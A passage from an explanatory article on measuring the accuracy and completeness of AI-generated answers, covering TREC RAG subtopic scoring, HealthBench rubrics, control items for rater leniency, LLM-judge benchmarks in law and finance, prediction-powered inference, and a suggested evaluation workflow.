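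The 2025 RAG track added a score for subtopics to the score for individual facts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes requests that cover several subjects at once, such as how sport affects society through athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. Each fact belongs to a subtopic, and an answer covers a subtopic if it fully contains at least one of that subtopic's facts. In the manual evaluation, the best system's answers contained 39% of the vital facts but covered 70% of the subtopics. An expert who judges comprehensiveness by subject could reasonably rate such answers highly. Reporting both figures shows whether an answer with low recall missed whole subjects or only details.

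The track also shows that scores depend on who or what checks the answers. When GPT-4.1 checked the same system's answers against the same facts, the system scored 48% instead of the assessors' 39%, and the system in second place overtook it. A year earlier, GPT-4o had been stricter than people, finding 27% of the edited facts fully present when people found 36%. Evaluators therefore can't apply a correction worked out for one judge to another.

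To catch false statements, the track separately checks whether a cited passage supports each sentence. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A true statement that isn't on the list of facts can still score 1, whereas precision against the list would count it as an error. However, a true statement with a poor citation can score 0, and the assessors had time to check only the first citation for each sentence.

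### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric can also take points away. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to score answers in conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, so an answer can gain points for advising emergency care and lose them for a dangerous recommendation.

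An invented rubric for the MRSA question shows how a rubric score can differ from recall. The rubric awards 5 points for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because it is so important, and 2 points for each of the other four drugs in the reference, for a maximum of 13. It deducts 3 points for each recommended drug that has no oral form. ChatGPT's answer would gain 8 points for naming the other four drugs and lose 6 for daptomycin and telavancin, so it would score 2/13, or 15%, compared with a recall of 80%. The rubric score is much closer to the specialist's low marks.

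Tetracycline, which is valid but missing from the list, neither gains nor loses points. A rubric therefore does not penalize valid answers that its writers forgot, but a response also loses no points for an error that nobody anticipated. A rubric also reflects its writers' opinions about what matters, and another physician might give the missing drug 2 points instead of 5.

HealthBench addresses this last problem with a subset of 3,671 conversations that uses only 34 criteria, each validated by several physicians. These cover critical behaviour such as referring someone to emergency care. The physicians' agreement makes the criteria more trustworthy, but it also restricts them to points that apply to many conversations, so they can't test whether an answer covers the details of one patient's case.

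Benchmark designers also choose whether an answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese clinical cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to answers below a minimum coverage that physicians helped set. HealthBench has no such minimum, so points earned on other criteria can offset a failure. A threshold is closer to how a doctor might reject an inadequate answer, but it hides differences between failing answers, and a single criterion can decide whether an answer near the threshold gets any credit.

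Rubrics still need a grader to apply them. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, and its developers later compared the model's judgments with physicians'. Narrow criteria leave a grader less room for leniency than a five-point scale does, but they still leave some.

### Measuring leniency with control items

None of these designs reveals how lenient the raters are. That takes control items, which are answers already known to be wrong. If the raters accept 40% of them, as in the invented example, and never reject a valid answer, the corrected share of valid answers is:

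(0.88 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.80

This matches the 80% from adjudication but comes from different evidence. Agreement between the two figures in a real study is good reason to trust them. If they differ, either the adjudicators were also lenient or the control items were unlike the model's real mistakes.

The correction needs a fair number of controls. If raters accept 8 of 20 controls, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, and the corrected share from 67% to 85%. If they accept 40 of 100, the plausible range for the corrected share narrows to 76% to 83%.

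The controls must also be as hard to spot as the model's own errors. If they are so obvious that raters accept only 10% of them, the formula gives (0.88 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 87%, which removes almost none of the leniency. Wrong answers that earlier models actually gave are probably better controls than invented errors. Evaluators should also include known valid answers, because the 1 in the formula is correct only if raters accept all of them. If raters accept only 90% of valid answers, the denominator becomes 0.90 − 0.40 and the corrected share is 96%.

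A benchmark of German law exams shows what easy controls can and can't establish. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 cases. The main score is the median mark from three language models that compare each essay with a reference solution. For every case, the researchers also submitted three controls:

- the case's own reference solution, which scored 100 in all 81 cases
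- the reference solution to a different case, which scored 0
- a copy of the facts of the case, which scored 0

The second control is well written and full of citations but answers the wrong question, so it is a good test of whether the judges reward legal style. However, as Zubaer and colleagues point out, the judges can recognise it without any legal judgement because they have the right solution in front of them. The controls also test only the two ends of the scale, while the judges differ in the middle. The judges gave Claude Opus 5, the best model, average marks of 70, 74 and 90. A reference solution with a third of its issues removed, or with one wrong step in the reasoning, would be a more informative control.

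Alongside the marks, the benchmark reports a reference-based score, the overlap between the laws that an essay cites and those that the solution cites. The two scores rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.94) but differ greatly in level. Claude Opus 5, for example, has 76 points for its essays and an overlap of 40%. Splitting the overlap into precision and recall shows that the models' main fault is omission, which cannot be seen from either headline score. On average, 56% of a model's citations are in the solution (precision), but they make up only 16% of the solution's citations (recall), because models cite about 15 provisions and the solutions cite 52.

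### Scoring each fact beside the whole answer

Asking raters about one quality at a time makes ratings easier to compare with a reference. Evaluators can also have the same people give both kinds of score. Constable, Roy and colleagues (2026) did this in *PULSAR*, when they tested a system that answers questions about an investment firm's documents. Experts at the firm wrote 75 questions and their reference answers. A language model then gave each answer from the new system and its predecessor an overall mark from 1 to 5 for completeness, and measured the share of the reference answer's facts that it contained.

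Three experts then re-scored the answers to 15 of the questions. They saw the two systems' answers labeled A and B, in random order, with nothing to show which system wrote which. They marked each of 64 reference facts as present or absent and scored each answer for completeness. The experts agreed closely on the facts (a kappa of 0.89) and on completeness (weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.96). The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.94 to 0.98 on facts and 0.83 to 0.86 on completeness.

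On the full set of questions, the new system averaged 4.15 out of 5 for completeness and included 73% of the facts. The old one averaged 2.55 and included 27%. Because the same judge gave both scores against the same answers, a high completeness score with a low share of facts would suggest that the difference comes from how the judge uses the scale. For example, the judge might consider the missing facts unimportant or reward good writing.

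This design is good at exposing leniency about completeness, and it takes little work, since re-scoring a fifth of the questions was enough to check the model. It can't reveal facts missing from the reference, because the experts and the model use the same list. Raters who have just ticked off the facts will tend to base the overall mark on them, so it is better to ask for the overall mark first.

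### Correcting many automated judgements with a few human ones

When a model judges thousands of answers, people can check only a few of them. Prediction-powered inference uses this small human sample to correct the model's average:

corrected average = model's average on all answers + average of (human verdict − model's verdict) on the sample

Suppose a judging model accepts 88% of 10,000 answers. Experts judge a random 100 of these and accept 80, while the model accepts 88 of the same 100. The experts' acceptance rate is 8 percentage points lower than the model's, so the corrected figure for all 10,000 answers is 88% − 8 points = 80%.

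The experts' 80 out of 100 alone would give the same figure with a larger margin of error, about 8 points either way. If the model and the experts disagree on only 10 of the 100 answers, the combined estimate has a margin of about 6 points, as if the experts had judged about 170 answers. The better the model predicts the experts' verdicts, the smaller the margin. A common refinement multiplies the model's verdicts by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, so that a poor model judge has less influence on the estimate.

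In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) extended the method to search results, where people judge individual products but the score describes a whole page. They tested it on shopping queries for which they knew the true share of relevant products in the top four results. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 3,000 more queries reduced it to 3.67, about what 44 human-labelled queries would have achieved. The gain was useful but far too small to make human labels unnecessary.

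They also used the method on a shopping service in India, with 100 human-labelled queries and about 8,400 others. The published percentages don't show the service's real level, so only the differences between them matter. Claude 3 Sonnet judged 82% of the top four results relevant. The corrected figure was 55% when people counted partly relevant products as irrelevant and about 90% when they counted them as relevant, so the automated judgements were too generous by the first standard and too harsh by the second.

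Prediction-powered inference corrects a model's average score to match the judgments of the people who rated the sample, so if they are lenient, the corrected average will reflect that. The sample also has to be random, so it can't consist only of unmatched answers or only of cases that were difficult for a model.

### An order of steps

These designs work best together, because the ones that correct the reference leave leniency alone and the ones that correct leniency can't complete a reference. A practical order is:

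1. Before looking at any outputs, decide how specific an answer has to be and write this into the matching rule.
2. Have people who haven't seen the outputs write the reference from documents or their own knowledge. Keep an unchanged copy for recall.
3. Pool the answers of all the systems, hide their sources, and mix in known wrong and known valid answers.
4. Have raters score accuracy and comprehensiveness separately, and only then show them the reference facts to mark as present or absent.
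5. Check a random sample of matches and non-matches. Repair the matches that failed because of wording or detail, and remove those that were too generous.
6. Have at least two experts adjudicate the remaining unmatched answers, or a random sample of them, with the evidence but without a model's verdict. Use the answers they accept for precision only.
7. Correct the raters' acceptance with the control items and compare it with the adjudicated precision. If they differ by more than chance would explain, check the adjudicators with control items too.
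8. If a model judges the rest of the outputs, have experts judge a random sample of all of them and correct the model's average.

Small studies can skip building a pool or applying prediction-powered inference. With one system and 50 answers, adjudicating every unmatched answer is easier. The unchanged reference and the control items are still worth keeping, because evaluators can't easily reconstruct them later.

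The figures to report depend on whether experts could in principle list every valid answer. They could for a closed list, such as the oral drugs that treat an infection. An open-ended task, such as finding a paper's weaknesses, has no definite number of valid answers.

| Task | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Accuracy before and after repairing matches; share of sampled rejections and acceptances that experts overturned; number of reference answers found to be wrong; accuracy with broader answers accepted |
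| Closed list | Precision before and after adjudication; recall against the unchanged reference, with matches repaired; number of entries and who wrote them; change in each system's score when its unique answers leave the pool |
| Open-ended | Adjudicated precision; recall of vital facts and of subtopics; raters' acceptance before and after correction; acceptance rates for wrong and valid controls; the full spread of ratings |

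All three also need margins of error, the number of raters and adjudicators, and a description of what the raters and adjudicators saw. For a closed list, a capture-recapture estimate can show how much the reference may be missing, but evaluators should state that it assumes independent lists. For an open-ended task, nobody knows how many valid answers there are, so evaluators should describe recall as the share of the reference that the model found.
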